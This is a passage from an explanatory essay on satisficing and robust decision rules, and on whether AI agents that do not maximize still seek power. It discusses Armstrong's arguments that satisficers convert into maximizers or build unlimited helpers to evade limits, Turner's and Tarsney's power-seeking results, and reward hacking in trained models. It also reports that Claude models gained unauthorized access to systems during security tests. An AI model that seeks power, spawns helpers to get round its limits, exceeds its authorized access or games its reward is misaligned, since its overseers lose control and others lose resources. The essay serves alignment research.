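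Robalino and Lempert used the 1,611 combinations to find the four parameters that mattered most to the spread of low-emission technology. They then compared the policies on a grid that varied those four parameters and the damage from climate change. They measured each policy's *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy in the same future. If three policies produce economic output worth 90, 88 and 85 in one future, their regrets are 0, 2 and 5.

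The tax alone had the lowest regret when users were alike, learned little from each other, and did not make the technology much cheaper by using it. When these effects were larger, the combination did better. The subsidy alone was never a good choice. Robalino and Lempert then calculated how likely the larger effects would have to be before a government should prefer the combination. Odds of about 1 to 2 were enough, so people with quite different forecasts could agree on the combination.

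They also searched about 5,000 other points for counterexamples. The tax alone did better in a few more cases, such as when users did not learn from each other at all or when energy costs had no effect on growth. At some points the results varied too much to tell which policy was better. This check is much wider than one in an info-gap analysis would be, although every future still comes from one model.

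The study is a better example of robustness than of satisficing, because it includes no threshold for acceptable regret. Mogensen and Thorstad found no general guidance on setting one in the work on Robust Decision Making, and they assume that users of the method must choose their own.

### Limiting how fast performance falls

Operations researchers have a version with an explicit target. In the model of Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, a decision maker first sets a target cost τ, which might be 10% above the lowest expected cost that the data suggest is possible. The decision maker then looks for the decision x with the smallest k ≥ 0 such that, for every probability distribution P,

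(expected cost of x under P) − τ ≤ k × (distance from P to the data).

If P matches the data, the distance is zero, so x must meet the target. If P differs from the data, the cost may exceed the target, but by at most k per unit of distance. Long and colleagues call k the *fragility* of the decision.

The usual alternative is to choose a radius around the data and minimize the worst expected cost within it. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) points out that a radius is hard to choose because it measures an abstract distance between distributions, while a target is an ordinary cost. In its experiments, robust satisficing was less sensitive to the choice of target than the alternative was to the choice of radius. Robust satisficing also did better than minimizing cost on the data, especially when data were scarce or conditions had changed.

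Like info-gap theory, Long and colleagues' model measures distance from a central estimate. But info-gap theory measures only how soon a decision fails as errors grow, while the model's measure, fragility, also accounts for how badly it fails. This can reverse a decision. When the farmer in the info-gap example needs 4.5 tonnes, the new seed is more robust by the info-gap measure. But its margin of error is three times as wide as the familiar seed's, so as errors grow, its yield falls three times as fast. If distance is measured in margins and a yield cannot fall below zero, the new seed has a fragility of 0.96 tonnes per margin and the familiar seed 0.45, so by this measure the farmer should plant the familiar seed.

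This does not make the agent in the stock example leave more for others. Suppose it needs an average of 20 units each of x and y to arrive, and a share can lose up to 90% of what the agent planned. If distance is measured as the fraction lost, a share of 20 units has a fragility of 20, and a share of 50 has a fragility of 16.7. Larger shares are less fragile, so the agent takes the whole stock. If a share can be lost entirely, every share of 20 or more ends up 20 units short in the worst case. These shares then tie, and the rule does not determine how much more than 20 the agent takes.

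A tolerant target need not produce slack either. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) applies the model to a seller choosing a price, and shows that at the least fragile solution, the seller's worst-case revenue, adjusted for fragility, equals the target. The seller gives up as much revenue as the target allows in order to reduce fragility.

### Giving every probability a say

Mogensen and Thorstad consider an agent whose evidence allows many probability distributions. Philosophers sometimes picture the distributions as a committee, with one member for each. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the standard rules let one or two members determine the choice, whatever the rest think.

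The best-somewhere and unbeaten rules always permit an option that is even one member's first choice. The cautious rule evaluates each option using only the member most pessimistic about it. Another rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, uses a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected utilities, so it depends on two members, the most pessimistic and the most optimistic about that option.

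Suppose two tax policies do equally well if markets work perfectly and equally badly if markets fail severely, but one does better in between. That one seems clearly preferable, but Hurwicz's rule ranks the two as equal. Requiring every member to rank an option first would not help, because often no option could meet that requirement.

The number of members that support an option seems to be what matters. Starr's *domain criterion* counts the distributions on which an option is best, while robust satisficing counts those on which it is good enough. For the walker in the unknown climate, where the chance of rain was anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, taking the umbrella and leaving it at home are each best on half of the range, so Starr's rule produces a tie. But if an expected utility of 4 is good enough, taking the umbrella is good enough on the whole range, and leaving it is good enough on only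 two thirds.

### Whether counting brings probabilities back in

"Two thirds of the range" sounds a lot like a probability. If the walker considers every chance of rain from 0.2 to 0.8 equally likely, the overall chance of rain is the average, 0.5. That is the kind of precise probability that the evidence was not supposed to justify. Starr openly treated all the distributions as equally likely, so the objection clearly applies to him.

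Mogensen and Thorstad tentatively reply, on behalf of robust satisficing, that a measure of how much of the set of distributions supports an option need not be a probability. A probability describes how likely each of several possibilities is to be the true one. On one view of imprecise evidence, the correct response to the evidence is the whole set of distributions, and even a perfectly rational agent would have no single distribution in mind. If so, no single distribution in the set is the correct one, and the measure does not describe how likely each is to be correct.

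They are not sure this works. The measure may seem appealing only because people implicitly treat it as a probability. Researchers who study deep uncertainty also often call the probabilities "unknown," which suggests that correct ones exist.

Analysts cannot give the reply at all when they count futures instead of distributions, as they usually do in Robust Decision Making, because exactly one future will happen. In 1972, the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this about their own measure of robustness, which was the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that a decision keeps open. Ranking decisions this way amounts to treating the outcomes as equally likely and scoring each one 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not. A count of Robalino and Lempert's 1,611 combinations would have the further problem of depending on which combinations their search happened to find.

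### Why count "good enough" instead of "best"

Even if counting probability distributions is legitimate, an agent could follow Starr and count those on which an option is best. Simon's argument that satisficing saves the effort of searching does not explain why the agent should instead count those on which an option is good enough, because the agent is comparing options it already has.

Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason in voting theory. Starr's rule resembles *plurality voting*, in which each voter names one favorite, while robust satisficing resembles *approval voting*, in which each voter names every acceptable candidate. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combination wins under either system. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination, one with a more generous subsidy, and its supporters divide equally between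 them, each version gets 30% under plurality voting and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would presumably approve of the other too, so the tax alone would still lose.

Vote-splitting may be an even bigger problem for a single agent than for an electorate. Voters can anticipate it and vote tactically, but Starr's rule always counts a probability distribution in favor of the policy that does best under it. An agent can also divide any policy into as many slightly different versions as it likes, so the result of Starr's rule may depend on how finely the agent happens to describe its options.

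Approval voting has this advantage only if the standard for approval stays fixed. A voter who approves only of a favorite is in effect casting a plurality vote. Regret is also a problem because it compares each option with the best one available, so adding a new option can raise the regret of the others by different amounts and change which of them wins. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold and reject the regret measure that is standard in Robust Decision Making.

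Supporters of using regret reply that policymakers want choices that will not look foolish later compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think vote-splitting matters more. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, although every policy would then have zero regret.

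This argument supports approval voting only over plurality voting. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the biggest gap in their case, since a voting method with no threshold might do better than approval voting.

### Counting ways of weighing the goods

Supporters of Robust Decision Making also want policies that hold up under different values. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, apply the method to disputes in which people disagree about what the problem is. Mogensen and Thorstad set differences in values aside to keep their discussion simple, but their comparison with voting extends easily to values if each admissible weighting of the goods is treated as a voter.

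Analysts already use plurality votes of this kind. *Stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis* (1998) describes a method for groups whose members do not have to state their preferences. The method measures the share of possible weightings that would make each option the best. A later version, *SMAA-2*, also considers how often each option comes second, third and so on.

In the stock example, suppose the agent again scores a division as wx + (1 − w)y, with w anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Each of the extremes (100, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 0) is then best on half of the weightings, so one of them wins a plurality vote.

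The result of an approval vote can depend on the threshold. The table shows the share of weightings on which each division is good enough. The figures for (0, 100, 0) are the same as those for (100, 0, 0).

| Threshold | (100, 0, 0) | (50, 50, 0) | (40, 40, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 60 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

With a threshold of 40, the agent rejects both extremes, because each fails on a quarter of the weightings. It may leave up to 20 units for everyone else, but it may also leave nothing, since (50, 50, 0) and even (75, 25, 0) pass on every weighting. With a threshold of 50, only (50, 50, 0) passes on every weighting. Above 50, no division does, and the agent satisfies the most weightings by giving everything to one side, as in a plurality vote. A very low threshold doesn't guarantee balance either, because at 30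 the extremes pass on every weighting.

Vote-splitting also happens with values. Suppose the agent can choose only between (50, 50, 0) and (73, 23, 4). The even split is better when w is below 0.54, which is 60% of the weightings. If a third option, (21, 71, 8), is added, it is best when w is below 0.42. The even split is then best on only 30% of the weightings, and (73, 23, 4) wins a plurality vote with 40%. With a threshold of 40, the even split passes on every weighting whether or not the third option is available.

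An agent could get the same answer without a threshold by comparing the options in pairs, since the even split beats either rival on most weightings. But if every division is available, any unit left for others then counts against the agent's choice. The division (50, 50, 0) beats (40, 40, 20) on every weighting, but a fixed threshold of 40 can prevent this difference from mattering, since both divisions are good enough.

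Measuring regret would bring the difference back. If an option is acceptable only when it scores within 20 points of the best available, (50, 50, 0) still passes on every weighting, but (40, 40, 20) passes on only half. With a stock of 1,000 units, an agent with a fixed threshold of 40 could take 40 units each of x and y and leave 920. An agent that had to score within 20 points of the best would need to take at least 960 units to pass on even one weighting. Mogensen and Thorstad choose between regret and a fixed threshold because of vote-splitting, but the choice also determines how much the agent can leave for others.

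### How to count the weightings

The worry about hidden probabilities is less serious for values than for futures. If the objective is vague, no admissible weighting is the correct one, so the share of weightings that support an option is not the probability that the option is right. Mogensen and Thorstad's reply therefore works better for vague values than for futures. The reply would fail if one weighting were correct and people merely didn't know which.

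But the agent still has to decide how to count the weightings. Instead of using w, it could describe each weighting by how many units of y a unit of x is worth, which ranges from 3/7 to 7/3. On that scale, (100, 0, 0) is best on 70% of the range instead of half. If it uses the number of units of x that a unit of y is worth, (0, 100, 0) is best on 70%. The weightings are the same in all three cases. An option that passes on every weighting avoids this problem because it gets 100% however the agent counts them. In the table, such options exist only up to a threshold of 50.

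So far every weighting has given z zero weight. Suppose instead that the weight on z can be anything from 0 to 0.4, with x and y sharing the rest in the same proportions as before. With a threshold of 30, the divisions that pass on every weighting leave others anywhere from 0 to 40 units. With a threshold of 33, they all leave others between 30 and 34 units, because taking everything fails on the weightings that give z the most weight. This is the first threshold here that requires the agent to leave something.

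The protection is fragile, however. Every division scores 33⅓ when all three goods have equal weight, so if the threshold is 34, no division can pass on every weighting. The agent then chooses the division that passes on the most weightings. If it counts each combination of w and the weight on z equally, that division is (50, 50, 0), which passes on 80% of them and leaves everyone else with nothing.

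## Whether agents that do not maximize still seek power or become maximizers

The agents in the earlier sections kept their original rule and divided a fixed stock. A more capable agent might rewrite its own program, build other agents or look for a larger stock. A satisficer could then turn itself into a maximizer. Even an agent that never maximizes might gather power, because power is useful for almost any goal.

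### A satisficer's reasons to convert

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a threshold. His example values each paperclip at 1 and has a threshold of 9, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Therefore

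expected utility with a maximizer in charge ≥ expected utility with a satisficer in charge.

If a satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by becoming a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan. Converting is easier when the plan is complicated and the satisficer can simply rewrite its own program. Armstrong allows one exception, when other agents penalize maximizers just for being maximizers.

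Suppose an agent in the stock example is content with an expected total of 40 units of x and y. It can meet that threshold by taking 40 units or by turning into a maximizer of x + y, which takes all 100.

This shows that the agent may convert, but not that it prefers to. One commenter asked why a satisficer with good enough prospects wouldn't just stay as it was. Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not meet the threshold, because an agent that could always meet it that way would never get anything done. But this shows only that the agent has to do something, which could be taking 40 units instead of converting. The agent's indifference between these options gives others little assurance, because whether it converts depends on how it breaks ties, as with the other choices a threshold leaves open.

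Another commenter found a case where a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its threshold. A game show contestant wants to get at least 9 paperclips on average. The host tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so she would average only 8.5. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for the 10, which raises her average to 9.

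She has this problem because she applies her threshold to one decision at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting herself. Armstrong concluded that such an agent already behaves like a maximizer. That is true here because no other strategy averages 9. If the threshold were 8.5, both strategies would meet it, and the agent could choose either.

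Her problem also disappears if her utility is capped, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. She then expects 8.5 whichever strategy she follows, so she gains nothing by converting. Armstrong answered that an agent with a capped utility is already a maximizer. But such an agent would rather have 9 paperclips for certain than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, whereas that chance would satisfy Armstrong's agent because its expected value is 10.

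Maximizing can also be risky. One commenter suggested that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world because people would oppose the attempt and could defeat it, whereas they might simply agree to a modest demand. Armstrong's inequality still holds, since a competent maximizer would also take the opposition into account. But a maximizer would accept risks that a satisficer doesn't need to take. It would probably prefer a 90% chance of an astronomical number of paperclips to a certain 20, so an agent that cares about reliably having 9 should not want a maximizer as its successor.

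Armstrong's satisficer doesn't aim for reliability in this sense, because its expected utility only needs to be high enough when it acts. Designers could require that its expected utility never fall below the threshold afterward. Armstrong thought such an agent would blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, since it could then never learn anything that lowered its expected utility.

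### Building a maximizer instead

An agent that cannot rewrite itself may still be able to build a helper. A commenter on Armstrong's post considered this a more realistic danger than the agent rewriting itself. Building a helper that gathers resources without limit is often a simple way to reach a modest goal, and the helper may keep gathering them after its maker is satisfied.

Armstrong (2015), in *The subagent problem is really hard*, extends the worry to other kinds of restriction. If designers tell an AI to achieve something with a limited amount of computation, it can use that computation to create a second AI with the same goal and no limit. Switching off the first AI then achieves little. A rule against creating helpers would need a definition of "helper", and Armstrong doubts that anyone has a good one. A corporation, an employee, or many pieces of code on different computers that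 occasionally communicate might all count.

In the stock example, designers might forbid the agent to take more than 25 units each of x and y. The agent could obey but build a helper that takes the other 50. A rule that at least 50 units must remain for everyone else, whoever takes the rest, would cover the helper too. This is why Armstrong has more hope for limits on an agent's influence than for limits on the resources it uses. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, look for a general definition of "low impact" that would keep even a powerful AI with a badly chosen goal from changing the world very much. If the definition had a gap, however, any helpers could still exploit it.

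In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), Armstrong lists what people seem to expect of a satisficer beyond meeting a threshold. It would not effectively help a maximizer of the same goal, effectively resist an agent working against that goal, or cause large side effects for small gains. An ordinary satisficer can fail the second condition badly. It may do very little while its threshold is secure, but if someone pushes it below the threshold, it has a reason to use everything it has to get back above it.

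A commenter proposed that the agent consider its options in order of effort and harm to others, and stop at the first that is good enough. An agent adjusting the light in a room would consider the curtains early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun almost certainly never. This is Simon's original rule with a carefully chosen starting point. The order has to include harm as well as effort because some harmful plans are easy, so designers must still say what counts as harm.

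### Agents with an upper bound

A satisficer can become a maximizer because its threshold is only a minimum. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong describes a "doubly bounded satisficer," which tries to keep its expected utility between a lower bound q and an upper bound r. It generally won't become a maximizer of its utility, since that could push the expected value above r. If the agent in the stock example wants an expected total of 40 to 50 units, becoming a maximizer would give it 100, which exceeds its upper bound.

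Such an agent can behave oddly. Suppose it will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and must choose one as its utility. Choosing at random gives an average of 1/2, and always choosing the higher number gives 2/3. If the agent needs an average very close to 25/48, it can choose the higher number when both are above 1/2 and choose at random otherwise. No natural utility function would make a maximizer do this. (Armstrong mistakenly gives this policy's average as 19/48. The higher of two numbers above 1/2 averages 5/6, not 1/3.) The agent may even prefer not to learn something, if it expects to use the information in a way that moves its average utility outside the required range.

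Armstrong claims only that the agent doesn't become a maximizer directly, and he doesn't consider the design useful in itself. When nothing is uncertain, the agent can become one that maximizes a different score, equal to 1 inside the bounds and 0 outside. If uncertainty later arose, this new agent would have a reason to spend the rest of the stock on guards and repairs, as the set-point agent did. The bounds also apply only to an average, so an agent that has a 45% chance of becoming a maximizer of x + y, and otherwise takes nothing, is within bounds because it expects 45 units.

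### Power and retargetable agents

Power can be useful even for a limited goal. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a superintelligent theorem prover that turns the Earth into computing equipment because each added piece makes it slightly more likely to settle its one conjecture. Like the cauldron agent, it maximizes the probability of success. It is less obvious that an agent would seek power if it stopped once its result was good enough.

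*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Its theorems show that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. The theorems cover only agents that choose optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called *retargetability*.

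The main example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Going right is the powerful choice because it keeps two endings available. Suppose the agent's utilities for the three endings are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible goals. If the ghost has the highest utility, swapping its utility with either the cherry's or the apple's produces a goal that favors going right.

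In general, suppose a setting of the agent, such as its utility function, makes it favor a set of outcomes A over a set B. The agent is retargetable from A to B in n ways if n different rearrangements of that setting make it favor B instead, and no two settings that favor A lead to the same rearrangement. Turner and Tadepalli prove that among all the rearrangements of any setting,

number that favor B ≥ n × number that favor A.

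The proof works by counting. Each setting that favors A is matched with n settings that favor B, and none of these is counted twice. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

The table applies five rules to the six goals. The first two satisficers choose at random among the endings that meet their threshold, and the last two take the first such ending they come to.

| Rule | Goals that favor the ghost | Goals that favor fruit | Ties | Average chance of fruit |
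|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Random satisficer, threshold 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Random satisficer, threshold 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Considers the ghost first, threshold 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Considers fruit first, threshold 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The average chance of fruit is the same in the first three rows. Those agents respond only to utilities, so each ending has the same average chance when every arrangement of the utilities is weighted equally. Lowering the threshold changes which goals lead to fruit, but doesn't make the agent less likely to go right on average.

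Turner and Tadepalli prove that their result covers any agent whose decision rule depends only on the expected utilities of its options. This includes satisficers that choose at random among acceptable options, agents that minimize utility, agents that pick the best of a few random options, and quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform.

The theorem doesn't cover every satisficer. It excludes an agent that considers the ghost first, which usually dies because its search order favors the ghost regardless of utility. It also excludes Simon's house seller, who takes the first good offer, and a quantilizer whose base distribution is human behavior. Whether these agents are moderate depends on the search order or, for the quantilizer, on the base distribution.

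The stock example shows the same effect for a single goal. As before, 1,891 whole-unit divisions give the agent at least 20 units each of x and y. Only one of them leaves 60 units for everyone else, while 61 leave nothing, because the agent can split a larger total between x and y in more ways. A satisficer that chooses at random among all 1,891 leaves others 20 units on average, even though it has no preference for a larger share.

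### From counting goals to predicting agents

"Tend" in the title of Turner and Tadepalli's paper refers to the share of possible settings, not the share of AI systems people are likely to train. In the Pac-Man example, a goal that ranks death first counts as much as one that ranks it last, even though developers don't choose goals by shuffling utilities among outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to suggest how the result might apply to trained systems. An agent can find a key in the first room but must pass through other rooms to reach a sword. If keys earn more than swords, it may stay in the first room. If designers swap the two rewards, a good training method produces an agent that leaves. An older method called DQN never produces an agent that leaves, whatever the items are worth, so designers cannot retarget it by changing these rewards. Turner and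 Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that the agents they train will then seek power under most reward functions.

They also say the result should not cause concern if an agent seeks power for purposes that people share, if its decisions are not retargetable, or if they are retargetable only over its immediate actions and not over final outcomes. The last distinction matters for agents that act randomly. Someone who turns a steering wheel at random will not get far, but someone who picks a random destination has to keep the car on the road to reach it.

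Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting an agent's behavior from rearrangements of its goals. He considers someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favor a crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit one. Thorstad argues that much the same is true of an intelligent agent with a reasonable capacity to learn values, trained in a reasonably well-chosen environment.

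He also imagines designers replacing the single state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same kind of theorem most goals would lead the agent there. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would recognize that Dreamland's states are all much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

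Thorstad aims these objections at the earlier theorem about optimal agents, but they apply to random satisficers too. If the Pac-Man designers listed five ways of dying and only two kinds of fruit, the count would favor death. Starr's rule had a similar problem with options that an agent could divide into many versions.

The objections show that a count of goals is not a probability, but they don't show that trained agents will have safe goals. An agent can also have a reason to take more without any rearranging. For example, an agent that wants at least 20 units each of x and y has a reason to take more when deliveries are unreliable. To predict what a particular agent will do, we need to know its goal, its rule for choosing and what it can do with extra resources.

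### Useful power and the pursuit of power

Thorstad also argues that power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it. He separates three increasingly strong claims. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. The third is that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

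This applies to satisficers and maximizers alike, provided the agent cares about something that seizing power would damage. Having several goals isn't enough. For example, the agent with thresholds for x and y has two goals, but neither gives it a reason to leave anything in z.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He assumes that agents maximize expected utility. His results therefore apply to an agent that has a capped utility or maximizes its chance of reaching a threshold, but not to Simon's house seller or a random satisficer.

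In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one situation allows everything that another does and more, an agent whose goals are unknown is more likely to choose the first, provided each outcome is equally likely to be the one it values. If the first situation extends the agent's options in every direction, for example by giving it more of an all-purpose resource, then every maximizer that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer it. Such an agent may also give something up or take a risk to get there.

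But real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out a single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

| Agent | Expected utility if it rules out one outcome | Expected utility if it boosts one outcome |
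|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A modest threshold makes an agent easier to please, which changes the kind of power it wants. An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants help reaching the one good outcome.

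The differences shrink when an agent has a chance at absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for a maximizer. Tarsney expects nearly absolute power to tempt most maximizers unless their other prospects are already very good or the downsides are very large. He thinks the general argument may be little use for prediction in a world where many agents limit each other's power.

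A threshold can make an agent less willing to seek power when its prospects are already good. In the earlier example with unusable units, an agent that took 26 units each of x and y had a 97.6% chance of getting enough of both. Suppose it can take that much without conflict. Complete control could raise its chance of success by at most 2.4 percentage points, so it would not try to take control if the attempt had a 3% chance of leaving it with nothing. An agent that maximizes x + y and could win 1,000 units would accept even a 90% chance of losing everything. If gaining more control involves no risk, however, the first agent will take it for those 2.4 points.

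Tarsney adds that one agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. The stock is different, because any unit the agent takes is unavailable to others. He also considers agents that are averse to power-seeking itself. This aversion could stop a particular agent from seeking power, but someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to expect aversion rather than attraction.

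### More requirements and vaguer ones

One commenter thought Armstrong's argument fails for a satisficer with several goals, because maximizing one of them could ruin the others. Armstrong replied that the agent could combine them into one. If it needs U₁ to exceed N₁ and U₂ to exceed N₂, it can use the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂ as its single goal. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent has to average each difference before taking the smaller one, or the combined test will be stricter than the original. With that correction, the reply works. In the stock example, an agent that maximized the smaller of x − 20 and y − 20 would choose (50, 50, 0).

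The commenter answered that the more goods an objective includes, the harder it will be for an agent to neglect an omitted good, because that good is more likely to depend on an included one. That may be true of many human values, but nothing in x or y depends on z.

Extra requirements can also make resources more valuable. Suppose again that a tenth of units are unusable, and that an agent wants a 95% chance of meeting all its requirements, each for 20 usable units. It has to take 25 units for one requirement, 51 for two and 78 for three. A fourth would bring the total to 104, giving the agent a reason to look for a larger stock. If the new requirement is instead that others get enough of z, the agent has to weigh anything it takes for itself against their needs, much as Thorstad weighs the money against the rule of law.

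Vague weights do little to make power less appealing. If the weight on x can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the best way to divide 100 units depends on the weighting, but on every admissible weighting the best division of 1,000 units is better than the best division of 100. Tarsney's strongest result holds for every utility function that isn't indifferent between all outcomes, so if an agent can expand its options in every direction, doing so is better on every such weighting. Vagueness also doesn't prevent an agent from becoming a maximizer. The unbeaten rule allows the agent to turn itself into a maximizer of 0.6x + 0.4y, because that maximizer would choose (100, 0, 0) and no other division is better on every weighting.

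Adding an upper bound leaves more for others. If the agent needs between 20 and 25 units each of x and y, only 36 whole-unit divisions are acceptable, and they leave others between 50 and 60 units. A random satisficer would leave 55 on average instead of 20. With a stock of 1,000 units, it would still have the same 36 choices for x and y, and would leave at least 950. But this assumes the agent can use the stock only as x or y. If it could also use units of z to build guards or helpers, limits on x and y would not prevent that, and the designers would need to limit z too.

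## Building thresholds and several objectives into trained models

In the earlier sections, designers chose the rule their agent follows. The developers of a language model can't choose the rule directly. They adjust billions of numbers in a neural network until its answers score well, and the rule the network follows results from that process. To get a model that accepts a good enough result, they have to put a threshold into something they control and hope the model learns it from training.

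### Three levels of objective

Developers begin with a written goal, which may be a formula, such as one point for each test that a program passes, or a text, such as "be helpful and harmless." No formula measures helpfulness, so developers often ask people to compare answers, and then fit a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The main model's *learned objective* is whatever goals or dispositions it acquires during training.

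A model can learn an objective that differs from anything its developers wrote. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task," which no developer would have written into the goal.

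Robust satisficing needs a list of requirements, a threshold for each, a best estimate, and some idea of how wrong the estimate could be. The table shows where developers can find these.

| | Written goal | Reward model | Learned objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Yes, if developers list them | Merged into one score, unless developers fit several models | Unknown |
| Thresholds | Sometimes | No | Unknown |
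| Best estimate | No | Yes, of people's preferences | Perhaps, but not in readable form |
| Range of error | Rarely | Only if developers compare several models | Perhaps, but not in readable form |

A reward model lacks thresholds because of how developers fit it. In the usual method, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, people prefer A about 88% of the time. Only the difference matters, so scores of 2 and 0 fit the comparisons as well as scores of 102 and 100. The scores therefore don't show where an answer becomes good enough. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) adds that comparisons don't capture how much better one answer is than another, so the scores can be very wrong even when they fit the comparisons perfectly.

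The learned objective is the hardest of the three to examine because researchers have to infer it from a model's behavior, its written reasoning or the activity inside the network. Written reasoning may become less useful for this. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

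### When the reward is a threshold

Suppose developers train an agent on the stock example and give it 1 point whenever at least 20 usable units each of x and y arrive, and 0 otherwise. The written goal is a pure threshold, but training favors whatever behavior scores higher on average, which here is the behavior most likely to meet the threshold. If some units are unusable, training pushes the agent toward taking the whole stock, like the agent described earlier that maximized its chance of success. The push is weak because the last units add little to the chance of success.

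If every unit works, training doesn't favor one acceptable division over another, and the agent may settle on whichever it tries first. The developers can't tell from the training score what the agent has learned, because one that learned to take 20 of each and one that learned to split everything in half could both get full marks.

Comparisons make a threshold even harder to teach. When raters must pick the better of two answers, one wins even if both are acceptable, and the reward model learns to score the winner higher. To teach a threshold, raters would have to judge separately whether each answer is acceptable.

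Vamplew and colleagues propose a reward that falls once the agent has enough. They also suggest training an agent for many possible thresholds at once, so that people can see how it behaves under each before they pick one. Developers then wouldn't have to guess the right threshold in advance, but they still wouldn't know whether the agent will respect it in situations unlike its training.

### Staying close to a reference model

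Developers don't usually let training raise the score at any cost. They compare the model with a *reference model*, typically the same model before this stage of training, and maximize

average reward − λ × (divergence from the reference model).

The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as they drift apart. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to

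(its probability under the reference model) × e^(reward/λ).

Cross and colleagues used the same exponential rule, with optimizing power k equal to 1/λ.

The formula shows why a weak penalty is dangerous. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 2 points. Training then inflates that answer's probability, relative to that of an accurately scored answer, by a factor of about 7 when λ is 1, 55 when λ is 0.5, and 3,000 when λ is 0.25. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high scores without doing what people wanted. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the formula to explain an earlier finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that continuing to optimize an imperfect reward eventually makes the true results worse.

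The penalty protects against moderate errors in the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, if rewards are bounded, the harm is at most the typical size of the error on the reference model's own answers, multiplied by a constant that depends on λ. A large error on an answer that the reference model almost never gives therefore adds little to this limit. But the reference model is itself trained, so the warning from Cohen and colleagues about learned base models also applies.

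The penalty limits how much the model's behavior changes. Unlike an info-gap analysis, it involves no threshold, but developers can add one. Suppose the reference model takes 20 units 90% of the time and 50 units otherwise, and λ is 10. If the reward is the number of units taken, training raises the chance of taking 50 from 10% to 69%. If the reward stops rising at 20 units, both choices earn the same reward, so the chance stays at 10%.

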